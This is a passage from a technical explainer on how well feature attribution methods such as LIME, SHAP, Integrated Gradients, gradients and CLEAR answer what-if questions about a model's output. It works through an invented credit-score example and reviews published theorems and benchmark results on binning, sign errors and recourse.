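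The bandwidth ν also matters for models with interactions. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied it on the wine data, one coefficient changed sign. They also show what can happen because LIME counts bins instead of measuring distance. If f is flat except for a bump in one region, an input far from the bump can get a large coefficient for a feature merely because its value for that feature lies in the same bin as the bump. For a what-if question, that coefficient suggests that the feature matters at this input, even though no small change to it would affect the output.

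### One indicator per bin

*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) distinguishes two ways default LIME loses information. Binning makes all incomes between 30 and 40 look the same. The 0/1 coding then makes all the other bins look the same as each other, so much of the information in the bins is lost even if they follow the model's behaviour closely. Sokol and Flach call linear surrogates on such codes "particularly flawed".

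The coefficients also depend on how many samples come from each of the merged bins, so a different sample can change the explanation of the same model. If the lowest income bin supplied twice as many samples as each of the others, the average outside C's bin would be 12.5 instead of 16.7, and C's coefficient would rise to 17.5.

The merging is easy to undo by giving the surrogate a separate 0/1 indicator for each income bin, which lets it fit all four averages. The estimated effect of C's move to the top bin is then 40 − 30 = +10, and that of a fall to the lowest bin is −30. For an additive model, these differences can also be recovered from default explanations of people in different bins. B's coefficient is +26.7 and C's is +13.3. Each is 4/3 of the distance between the bin's average and the overall average of 20, so three quarters of the difference between the coefficients gives the 10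 points. A collection of SHAP values traces out an additive model in a similar way, but with one point per person instead of LIME's one per bin.

Even with separate indicators, the values are still binned. The next table shows the surrogate's predictions for C with the original four bins and with each bin cut in half.

| C's income changes from 38 to | One indicator for each of 4 bins | One indicator for each of 8 half-width bins | True change |
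|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 41 | +10 | +5 | +4 |
| 15 | −30 | −35 | −36 |

For an additive model, the error has a simple form:

predicted change − true change = (g(old) − average in old bin) − (g(new) − average in new bin)

C has 6 points more than the average of the 30–40 bin, and everyone in the top and bottom bins has their bin's average, so the estimates for both large moves are 6 points too high. In the half-width bin from 35 to 40, the average is 35 points and C is 1 point above it, so both errors shrink to 1 point. In general, if g changes by at most L points per unit and incomes lie symmetrically within each bin, neither bracket can exceed L times half the width of its bin, so halving the bin widths halves the worst-case error.

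However narrow the bins are, the surrogate predicts no effect for a change within a bin and a full step for a tiny change that crosses an edge. With the original four bins, it predicts an effect of +10 for a rise from 39.9 to 40.1, when the actual effect is +0.2. Its estimates are useful only for changes that are large compared with the bin width. Narrow bins also don't help with interactions, because a linear surrogate gives each income bin a single coefficient regardless of the applicant's savings.

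Garreau and von Luxburg suggest thinner bins to users who think the exact value of x matters. But LIME's default coding still merges all bins other than C's. With p bins, C's coefficient is then p/(p − 1) times the difference between the bin's average and the overall average of 20. As p grows, the coefficient approaches 36 − 20 = 16, which is C's SHAP value. Thinner bins alone therefore turn LIME's answer into an ordinary attribution and bring it no closer to a what-if estimate. They also leave fewer samples in C's bin. Of the default 5,000, about 1,250 land there with four bins and about 50 with a hundred.

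One can also place the cuts better instead of adding more. Quartiles depend only on where the data lie, so a single bin can span a sharp change in the model's output. Sokol and Flach propose choosing the cuts with a decision tree, which splits the data where doing so makes the outputs on each side more alike. They compared trees with quartiles on four public datasets, measuring how much the outcomes varied inside each cell. To beat the quartile grid, a tree needed 80 cells against the grid's 441 on house prices, and 224 against 428 on a diabetes dataset.

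The comparison favours the trees somewhat, since Sokol and Flach scored them on the same data used to grow them, and they used recorded outcomes instead of a model's outputs. Still, a binned surrogate can't represent variation inside the cells, so less of that variation should mean smaller errors. They also recommend using the tree as the surrogate, because it keeps combinations of bins separate and can therefore represent interactions.

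### What binning does to attributions in practice

SHAP does not bin features itself, but analysts often bin a feature such as age before applying any explanation method. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how this affects SHAP values. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether each person's income exceeded $50,000. They then grouped ages into a few bins, retrained the model, and compared each person's SHAP values with those from exact ages. Binning changed age's rank among the features by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. With more bins, age regained importance on average.

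They retrained the model each time, so part of the movement comes from a different f. In another example, they kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the median age of its bin, using twelve bins of equal width. For one person, age dropped from first place to fifth. The model would still have given the same output for any age entered, so the answers to what-if questions about it hadn't changed, but age would have looked much less important to an auditor reading the SHAP values.

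Hwang and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this. They used an optimiser to search for the bin edges that pushed age furthest down the ranking. On the income data, the SHAP values still added up to the original decision for at least 88% of people. They describe the model as fixed in these searches, but in their formal definition of the attack it is trained on the binned feature, so the single example is clearer evidence about a fixed model.

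Patel (2026), in the preprint *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether such changes exceed the noise of the explanation methods. KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so running either twice on the same input gives slightly different numbers. Patel trained a random forest on the UCI Adult census data and froze it, then replaced ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten bins of equal width or equal population, and explained the same 120 people each time. The table gives the typical change in age's attribution as a multiple of the change from rerunning the method.

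| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal population | 17 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal population | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal population | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's attribution changed by more than its own noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two, both with three bins. When Patel measured age's share of the total attribution, LIME exceeded its noise in only one condition. The changes shrank as the bins got narrower. Between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value of age but no change in predicted class, so an unchanged decision is weak evidence that binning has preserved the explanation.

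The order of the features barely changed. The median rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.979 in every condition. Hwang and colleagues found jumps of up to 20 places, but those are extremes from retrained models and concern only the rank of age. Age also moved in Patel's data, by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP with three equal-width bins.

Patel also proves an identity that explains what KernelSHAP does with binned data. Let q be the function that replaces an age with its bin's midpoint, and let B be the baseline. Then

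KernelSHAP(f∘q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

where f∘q is the model with the binning step in front of it. Because q changes one feature and leaves the rest alone, it makes no difference whether KernelSHAP fills in absent features from the baseline first and bins afterwards, or the other way round. Explaining a model behind a binning step is therefore the same as explaining the original model for a binned person against a binned population.

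If the bank put C's income of 38 through such a step, it would become 35, the midpoint of the bin. The income points would be 30, the average would still be 20, and C's SHAP value for income would fall from 16 to 10, which is the correct attribution for someone who earns 35. If the bank does bin incomes before scoring them, then it uses f∘q to decide C's application. A rise from 38 to 39 adds nothing to that model's score, and a rise to 41 adds 10. The surrogate with one indicator per bin predicted both results, and its answers are wrong only when the explanation bins incomes but the model does not.

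The identity doesn't hold for LIME in Patel's set-up, because LIME samples unbinned ages and fits a straight line to what binning has turned into a step function. The line may smooth out several steps, which is one possible reason LIME's attributions changed so little. Patel offers two others. LIME's noise may hide a real effect, or LIME's intercept may absorb a change in the output that, because of completeness, would have to appear in some SHAP value. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

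Patel's study covers one feature of one dataset and one type of model. Patel also had to switch off LIME's quartile binning in the main runs, because it would have binned the ages even in the condition with exact ages. The LIME figures therefore describe a line fitted to age in years, not the default method that gave C a coefficient of +13.3. In separate runs with default binning, the surrogate accounted for a median of about 62% of the variation in the model's outputs over the weighted samples, compared with about 54% for the straight line. The bins fit better overall, but a surrogate can fit thousands of random samples fairly well and still be wrong about the effect of changing one feature for one person.

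Patel notes that a method that returned the same numbers for everyone would be perfectly stable, so stability isn't evidence of correctness. Neither Patel nor Hwang and colleagues tested whether an attribution correctly predicts the model's output at a different age.

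## What can be proved about inferring model behaviour from attributions

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for SHAP and a wide class of similar methods, the attributions at one input can't reliably show whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. The proof doesn't depend on binarised features, which White and d'Avila Garcez had identified as the source of the problem. It also covers Integrated Gradients, which never turns a numeric feature into a 0 or a 1.

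### Attributions as evidence in a hypothesis test

Suppose applicant A, who earns 30, has the attributions for the application and wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income in some interval around 30, and the alternative that it falls there. To decide between them, A can use any function that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, so the decision may be random.

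Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that A keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that A rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. Similarly, an ordinary statistical test's 5% error rate must hold for every distribution that the null hypothesis allows.

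A rule that ignores the attributions and always rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The two add up to 1, and this is what random guessing means here. The theorem is that for any attribution method with two properties, and for any rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule based on the attributions can beat guessing in the worst case.

### Two properties and two assumptions

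The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output. Linearity means that if f is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j gets the attribution it would get if f_j were the whole model. Each f_j can have any shape. SHAP with interventional absence has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients as long as f is smooth enough. The plain gradient and LIME lack completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

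In the proof, completeness is the property that ties the attribution to the model's behaviour far from x, though it is usually considered an advantage. Sarpong and Commey organise their survey of attribution methods around such properties, partly because they hold for a method whatever the dataset or architecture.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline has some probability outside the interval that the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the interval is enough. The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units, which are themselves piecewise linear, meet this condition if they are large enough. Some such assumption is necessary, because if the user knows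 that the model is linear, the attributions do reveal its behaviour.

### Bending the model where the user isn't looking

For an additive model, the two properties force any such method to give feature j the same attribution as SHAP does:

f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

The average is taken over the whole baseline, including values outside the interval. Therefore, for any behaviour of f_j inside the interval and any target attribution, one can adjust f_j outside the interval until the average produces that target.

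In the credit score example, A asks about incomes between 25 and 35. Let the income points rise from 10 to 30 over that interval, as in the original model, and stay at 10 below it. Above 35, they start at 30 and change by b for every further €1,000. The average excess over 35 in the invented population is 4.0625, counting incomes at or below 35 as zero excess. The average income points are therefore 20 + 4.0625b. A has 20 points, so A's attribution is −4.0625b.

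The behaviour inside the interval can also be reversed, so that the points fall from 30 to 10. Everyone below 25 then gets 30 points, and the points above 35 start at 10 and again change by b. The average is still 20 + 4.0625b, so A's attribution is the same.

| Income points between 25 and 35 | Change per €1,000 above 35 | A's attribution for income | Effect of a rise of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rise from 10 to 30 | −0.8 | +3.25 | +10 |
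| fall from 30 to 10 | −0.8 | +3.25 | −10 |
| rise from 10 to 30 | +0.8 | −3.25 | +10 |
| fall from 30 to 10 | +0.8 | −3.25 | −10 |

If A sees an attribution of +3.25, the model could be either of the top two in the table. Both give the same attributions, so any rule that relies on attributions must treat them alike. If a rule rejects "the output rises" with probability r, its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity is at most r, and the theorem follows. Conversely, the table shows that models that respond identically to A's pay rise can give attributions with opposite signs.

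None of these models is steeper anywhere than the original credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still holds when the model's steepness is limited, so knowing that the model changes gradually doesn't help.

### From the direction of a change to its size

Since no rule can reliably tell whether a €5,000 rise would raise or lower the score, none can reliably estimate by how much. This remains true even if the bank promises that income points never fall as income rises, because A's original attribution of 0 fits both the actual credit score, where the €5,000 rise adds 10 points, and a score that gives everyone 20 income points, where it adds nothing.

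Even for a very small change to a feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to separate models that respond to the feature from models that hardly do, because the averages they compute still depend on the model's behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient separates these models perfectly when the change is small enough.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case might be rare in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also worked out an average, for a family of models with a single feature:

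f(x) = axⁿ − x

Here n is a fixed integer of at least 2, a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is x = 1. The average of Xⁿ over the baseline must lie between 1/2 and 1, and the proof also assumes that the average of X is zero. With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is a(1 − E[Xⁿ]) − 1. The slope of f at the input is na − 1, which has the opposite sign to the attribution whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − E[Xⁿ]). That range always includes the interval from 1/2 to 2, where a standard normal variable falls about 28.6% of the time.

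So the sign of the attribution is wrong for more than a quarter of these models. For example, when n = 2, a = 1 and E[X²] = 0.75, the attribution is −0.75, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The share depends on the family of models and the distribution of a, so it isn't an error rate for trained models.

To test trained models, they used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten neural networks on each and explained 20 test examples. For each numeric feature they examined, they made 20 copies of the example, changing only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies. For images, they did this for a sample of ten pixels.

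These outputs were used to determine the correct answers for two tasks. In one, the user had to decide whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it, and answered yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold. In the other, the user had to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and relied on the attribution's absolute value. Trying 40 thresholds showed the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

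SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks, but not all. On images, every method was close to guessing. The tests used a version of LIME that fitted a linear model to the original, unbinned features, using samples close to x, so its successes don't carry over to default LIME. Results were similar for shifts from 1% to 50% of the range.

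The direction test is harder on SHAP than necessary. In a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative attribution when the person's value is below average, and the experiment's rule doesn't correct for the value's distance from the average. If inputs lie symmetrically around the average, the rule does no better than guessing, even on a linear model. This probably helps explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as its baseline than with the mean. No value lies below the minimum, so the sign is always right in a linear model.

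Bilodeau and colleagues defend the rule by citing researchers who had used SHAP and Integrated Gradients that way to decide which features to adjust. The experiments are good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence that no better rule exists for networks like these. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers even rules designed for a particular input and baseline. The experiments also tested only direction and sensitivity, not whether anyone could estimate the size of a change.

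### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that no rule works for every model in a rich class. A user who can exclude some of those models, or who knows something about how training shapes a network, may do better. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this, but argue that the user has to supply that knowledge because the attributions don't contain it.

The theorem also concerns the attributions of a single input, and its proof can't easily be extended to several inputs. The models it constructs are all additive, so a second attribution, at an income of 35, would distinguish the models in the top two rows of the table (+13.25 against −6.75). A similar theorem about collections of attributions would need counterexamples with interactions, like those that make a SHAP dependence plot misleading.

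The theorem doesn't cover a baseline that lies entirely inside the interval, such as one placed at the shifted input, whose attributions do contain the effect. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes this kind of comparison when it divides up the change in output between an input and a chosen counterfactual input. Neighbourhood SHAP gives nearby people more weight, but the theorem still applies as long as some weight remains outside the interval. A suitable bend there can produce any attribution, although the bend may have to be much sharper.

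The result doesn't cover conditional SHAP, which can assign nonzero attributions to features the model ignores and so lacks linearity in this sense. Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar result to hold but thought it would need a different proof.

### A zero for the feature that matters

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a counterexample with interactions. It is a continuous regression model that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Earlier examples of misleading SHAP values relied on classifiers or sudden jumps in the output, which made them easy to dismiss as artificial.

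The model has two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 2. In one version, its output is as follows.

| | x_1 up to 1 | x_1 from 1 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| **x_2 up to 1** | x_1 | x_1 + 4(x_1 − 1) |
| **x_2 from 1 upwards** | x_1 + 28(x_1 − 1)(x_2 − 1) | x_1 + 4(x_1 − 1)(2 − x_2) |

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. While x_1 stays at 1, every term that contains x_1 − 1 vanishes, so changing x_2 has no effect. Raising x_1 to 1.5 raises the output to 3.5. A user who asks what would happen if one feature changed should therefore learn that only x_1 matters.

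The SHAP values are 0 for x_1 and 1 for x_2. The average output is 0 with both features absent, 1 with only x_1 present, 2 with only x_2 present, and 1 with both. Adding x_1 first raises the average output by 1 and adding it second lowers it by 1, so its contributions average to 0. Adding x_2 first raises the average output by 2 and adding it second changes nothing, so its contributions average to 1. Because the features are independent, conditional and interventional absence give the same result.

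This example goes beyond the additive models in the proof of Bilodeau and colleagues, because x_2 gets all the credit even though it has no effect at any value for this person. In an additive model, such a feature always gets an attribution of 0.

The word "pervasively" in the title overstates the results for regression. Létoffé and colleagues prove that such regression models exist, but not that training often produces them. Their input also lies exactly on the line x_1 = 1, where changing x_2 has no effect on the output, though at x_1 = 0.5 it can. The misleading attribution can be arbitrarily large, but a larger one requires a steeper model.

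*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares what different importance measures can establish about irrelevant features. If f ignores a feature along the whole path from the baseline to x, Integrated Gradients gives that feature zero. But a zero doesn't show that f ignores the feature, because positive and negative slopes along the path can cancel. Shapley values have the same one-way guarantee. For a causal version of Shapley values, Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation and no evidence that it is common in practice.

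The guarantee does imply that if a feature's exact interventional SHAP value isn't zero, the model uses that feature somewhere. An auditor who finds a non-zero exact value for a forbidden feature has therefore shown that the model uses it. But the model may use it only for inputs far from those of the person in question, and x_2 in the example shows that the feature may make no difference to that person at all.

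*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a separate problem with correlated features. If two correlated features have equal effects, any model that gives one of them the larger attribution has a counterpart with the same loss and the opposite ranking. In simulations with equal effects, the ranking flipped about half the time, and changing the type of SHAP value didn't help. This matters to someone who wants to learn about the data from a trained model. It is less of an objection to attribution as a guide to f, because two models that split an effect differently between correlated features can also give different answers to the same what-if question.

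### Why advice about direction has to jump

Attributions could also help with the inverse question, by showing a person which way to change their inputs to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, ask whether such advice can also be stable, meaning that similar people get similar explanations.

They assume that a person can change their input by at most a certain distance and has a goal, such as reaching a pass mark or raising a score by a given amount. A method is "recourse sensitive" if its attributions, read as an arrow, point towards some input within reach that meets the goal. The length of the arrow doesn't matter, and if no such input exists, the arrow can point anywhere. A method is robust if the arrow changes continuously with the input. They prove that for every such goal that depends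 only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

Their example is a website that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background have too little contrast. Let d be the person's brightness minus the background's, and suppose the website accepts a picture if d² is at least 1. A user can change d by up to 1.2. At d = 0.5, only making the person lighter works, so the attribution must be positive. At d = −0.5, only making the person darker works, so it must be negative. If the attribution changes continuously with d, it must be zero somewhere in between. A zero attribution gives the user no direction, even though they could fix the picture from any d in that range.

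Recourse on its own is easy to provide. The arrow from x to the nearest acceptable input always provides it, but that arrow reverses as d passes through 0. Fokkema and colleagues give examples in which SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad fail to provide recourse, and one in which counterfactual explanations fail to be continuous. One solution is to return several arrows at once, so that the user learns that either a lighter or a darker picture would be accepted. Another is to restrict the models, for instance to linear ones.

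The conflict arises near inputs where the right direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input. The conflict also does not affect the forward question. If f is continuous, then for a fixed change δ, f(x + δe_j) − f(x) is continuous in x, so an answer to A's question about a €5,000 rise can be both correct and stable. Advice about which way to move sometimes has to differ between two almost identical people, so a sudden jump in that advice isn't in itself a sign of error.

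### What a user can learn by running the model

These limits apply to a user who has only the attributions. For a user who can run the model, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result about detecting whether an output responds to a feature. Measure the output from its current level, and suppose that it either never rises above zero as the feature increases by up to δ, or reaches at least ε somewhere along the way. Suppose also that the output changes by at most L per unit. The user picks n random values in the range, runs the model on each, and concludes that the output responds if any result is above zero. This test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

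1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula comes from the limit on steepness. If the output reaches ε at some value, it must stay above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. That stretch is 2ε/L long, so each random query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ).

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the probability is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. If several features can change together, the probabilities multiply, so for ten features the probability is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 evaluations then give a sensitivity of over 90%, but by their formula 20,000 gives 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. They also prove that no other way of choosing queries can do much better on every such model, so the number of queries needed inevitably grows steeply with the number of features.

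The formula overestimates sensitivity when the output peaks at the end of the range, such as when it rises steadily, because only one side of the stretch then lies inside the range. The probability for one feature falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and five queries give a sensitivity of 67%. If the output peaks at the end of the range for each of ten features, reaching 90% sensitivity takes more than 22 million evaluations.

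Nearly all of this computation goes into searching for a change that matters. Applicant A has already named the change, a rise of 5 in income with savings held fixed, so they need the model's output at only one other input.

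## Methods that keep the numeric scale: slopes, local regressions and direct queries

SHAP and default LIME both replace an income with a 0 or a 1. Several other methods keep it in euros, so their answers are at least in the units of the what-if question. The simplest uses the slope of f at the applicant's input.

### The slope at one point

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x_j is the rate at which the output changes as feature j moves and everything else stays fixed. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the forward marginal effect:

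f(x + δe_j) − f(x) ≈ δ · ∂f/∂x_j

The estimate follows the tangent, so its error depends on how much f bends along the way. If the second derivative of f with respect to x_j stays between −M and M over the whole step, the error is at most

Mδ²/2

Halving the step therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter. The insurance premium x_1 − x_2² from the discussion of SHAP has a second derivative of −2 in x_2, so M = 2. At x_2 = 4 the slope is −8. If x_2 rises by 1, the tangent gives a change of −8, but the true change is −9. If x_2 rises by 0.1, the tangent gives −0.8 and the true change is −0.81. The errors, 1 and 0.01, equal the bound for each step.

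*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* points out that even in a model as simple as logistic regression, a feature has a non-linear effect on the predicted risk. Suppose such a model gives an applicant a 50% chance of approval, and the log odds rise by 0.1 for every extra €1,000 of income. The slope is then 2.5 percentage points per €1,000. For an extra €3,000, multiplying by the slope gives a rise of 7.5 points, close to the true effect of 7.4. For an extra €30,000, it gives 75 points, which would take the probability to 125%, while the true effect is 45 points.

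The bound requires a value for M, which the gradient doesn't supply, and no finite M exists where f has a kink. The invented credit score has a kink at an income of 40, just above applicant C's 38. For a rise of 10, the gradient estimate for C is 20 points, but the true change is 4. Dividing C's SHAP value by the distance from the average produced the same error. The gradient is correct for a rise of 5 from A's income of 30 (10 points) and from B's income of 50 (0 points). In a neural network with ReLU units, the gradient is also exact up to the first kink, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed beyond that.

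The problem is worse for tree-based models. A decision tree splits the inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. A random forest averages many trees, so its output along any one feature is a staircase with many small steps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it doesn't exist, so the gradient estimate is zero for every δ. Approximating the slope numerically doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how far apart the compared inputs are. If a forest's score has a step of 1 point at an income of 38.01, comparing the outputs at 37.98 and 38.02 gives C a slope of 25 points per €1,000, but comparing those at 37.995 and 38.005 gives a slope of 0.

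### Lines fitted over a neighbourhood

A slope taken over a wider stretch of incomes smooths out the steps, and this is what LIME provides if the user turns binning off. It still fits a weighted linear regression, but to the actual incomes. In White and d'Avila Garcez's description, the weight of a sample is √exp(−d²/w²), where d is its Euclidean distance from x after LIME has put the features on a common scale, and w is the kernel width. The coefficient for income is the slope of the fitted line, so multiplying it by δ gives a what-if estimate. (If the software reports the coefficient per standard deviation, the user must convert it first.)

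The estimate depends on how wide the neighbourhood is. The table gives C's estimated effects from lines fitted to incomes spread evenly over a window around 38, all weighted equally.

| Estimate for C | Rise of 1 | Rise of 5 | Rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at 38 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Line fitted from 33 to 43 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Line fitted from 28 to 48 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| True effect | 2 | 4 | 4 |

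Widening the window improves the estimates for large rises but worsens the estimate for a small rise. Even with the widest window, the estimated effect of a rise of 10 is more than three times too large, because half of the window lies below C's income. The score is steep there, and that range is irrelevant to a question about a rise.

The wrong kernel width can also reverse the sign of LIME's estimated effect. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* reproduces an example from Molnar in which the model's output falls as x rises from 1.6. With kernel widths of 0.75 and 2, LIME's line indicates no effect or a positive one. Users have little basis for choosing the width because it has no meaning outside LIME, whereas a rise of €3,000 is easy to understand.

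White and d'Avila Garcez raise another problem: LIME's line need not pass through the prediction it is meant to explain. They recorded the outputs of the regressions fitted in LIME's online tutorial, which explains a random forest trained on measurements of iris flowers. In about 20% of the explanations, the regression's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. LIME displays the coefficients but not this output, so a user of the tutorial wouldn't notice the difference.

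An offset like this doesn't affect a forward estimate, which uses only the slope, but it matters a great deal for the inverse question. If the model gives a probability of 0.40, the regression gives 0.48, and the boundary is at 0.50, the regression puts the applicant at a fifth of the true distance from the boundary. A larger offset could put them on the wrong side.

### Fitting the regression out to the boundary

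White and d'Avila Garcez designed CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) to fix these faults. It explains f at an input x as follows.

1. It takes each feature in turn and runs f on values further and further from the actual one, in regular steps and with the other features fixed, until the class changes. The distance covered is the feature's actual b-perturbation.
2. It makes up 50,000 inputs, drawing numeric features from a uniform distribution and categories in proportion to their frequency in the training data, and runs f on all of them.
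3. It keeps about 200 of these that lie near x. A third come from each side of the decision boundary and a third from a band around it.
4. It fits a regression to the 200 inputs, adding terms step by step. The fitted curve must pass through the model's actual output at x. It can include squares, products of two features and 0/1 indicators, and the user can choose a linear or a logistic form.
5. It sets the regression's output to the boundary value and solves the equation for one feature. This gives an estimated b-perturbation.
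6. It reports the absolute difference between the estimated and the actual b-perturbation, which White and d'Avila Garcez call the fidelity error.

Because CLEAR reports its own errors, the user can change the number or type of terms and try again. The user can also add the boundary points from step 1 to the regression data, with a weight of 10 each instead of 1.

Step 3 gives a person far from the boundary a neighbourhood that stretches all the way to it. This looks odd for a local method, but it is needed because White and d'Avila Garcez require a rule that also covers the nearest cases with a different decision. C's income shows why this helps. If we force a straight line through C's actual score and fit it only to incomes between 38 and 48, the estimated effect of a rise of 10 is 5.9 points, much closer to the true 4 than anything in the table above. Adding a squared term gives 2.9 for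 a rise of 10 and 4.5 for a rise of 5, and the true effect is 4 in both cases.

One of their worked cases uses a neural network trained on the Pima Indians Diabetes data. The network gave a patient a probability of 0.69 of having diabetes, and the boundary was at 0.5. CLEAR fitted a logistic regression with terms for glucose, blood pressure and the square of glucose. Setting the probability to 0.5 turned it into a quadratic equation in glucose, and CLEAR chose the solution closest to the patient's actual value. Glucose was 0.537 on the rescaled measure they used, and the solution was 0.025, so the estimated b-perturbation was −0.512. The search in step 1 had found an actual value of −0.557, which makes the fidelity error 0.045. (The preprint prints the squared term with opposite signs in two successive equations, so readers can't check the solution from the printed formula.)

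A CLEAR report on another patient, with a probability of 0.72, is less flattering.

| Feature | Actual value | Value at the boundary | CLEAR's estimate of that value | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.24 | −1.08 | −0.72 | 0.37 |
| Body mass index | 0.65 | −0.89 | −0.73 | 0.17 |
| Age | 0.36 | −0.92 | −0.74 | 0.18 |

All three estimates stop short of the boundary, as did the estimate for the first patient. Anyone who lowered their glucose to −0.72 would still get the same classification. The fidelity error is an absolute value, so it treats stopping just short of the boundary the same as going slightly too far, although only the second changes the decision. (The age row describes the model's inputs, since a patient can't become younger.)

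### CLEAR against LIME

White and d'Avila Garcez compared the two methods on five public datasets. They trained a support vector machine on the iris data and neural networks on the rest, explained 100 test cases from each dataset, and repeated this 20 times with new synthetic data. They scored each method by the share of b-perturbations with a fidelity error below 0.25, excluding those that would move a feature outside its range in the training data.

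| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

The abstract claims that CLEAR's fidelity averages "over 40% higher" than LIME's, meaning percentage points. The gap between the LIME column and the plain CLEAR column averages 41.6 points, and CLEAR's share of accurate estimates is 2.7 to 3.9 times LIME's.

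White and d'Avila Garcez ran LIME with favourable settings. They turned binning off, raised the number of samples to 15,000, allowed up to 14 features and tried several kernel widths. LIME's low scores are therefore evidence about lines fitted to actual values, not about LIME's default bins. CLEAR still did much better than LIME when they removed its squared and product terms, so much of the gain probably comes from how CLEAR chooses the neighbourhood and from forcing the regression to pass through x.

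The last column is less reliable than the middle one because its regression is fitted with heavy weight on the boundary points and then scored on how well it recovers those same points. A high score shows that the regression is flexible enough to pass near them, but it gives little information about the curve at other inputs. Plain CLEAR is therefore the fairer comparison with LIME.

The threshold also allows fairly large errors for people near the boundary. The feature values appear to be standardised, so an error of 0.25 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the invented population of credit applicants, that would be €3,800. Applicant A needs a rise of €3,000 to pass, so an estimate that A needs no rise would count as accurate.

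However, recovering a b-perturbation is a harder test than estimating a forward effect. On the credit card data, LIME's regressions had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 (they accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in the model's outputs over the samples) and put over 94% of test cases in the right class, but their outputs were off by 0.08 at x. If the probability rises by 0.1 per standard deviation of a feature, an offset of 0.08 moves the estimated boundary by 0.8 standard deviations, more than three times the threshold, even if the slope is exactly right. LIME's 12% therefore doesn't mean that 88% of its forward estimates would be wrong, and White and d'Avila Garcez didn't measure the accuracy of those estimates.

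A regression can fit its data extremely well and still miss the boundary. In one run on the Adult data, without forcing the curve through x, CLEAR's regressions had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 and classified 98% of cases correctly, yet only 59% of the estimated b-perturbations were within the threshold. R² measures the fit over all the synthetic inputs, and those on the line that a what-if question follows may be a very small share of them. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* makes a related criticism of using R² to judge LIME, because the samples used to calculate R² are themselves so uncertain.

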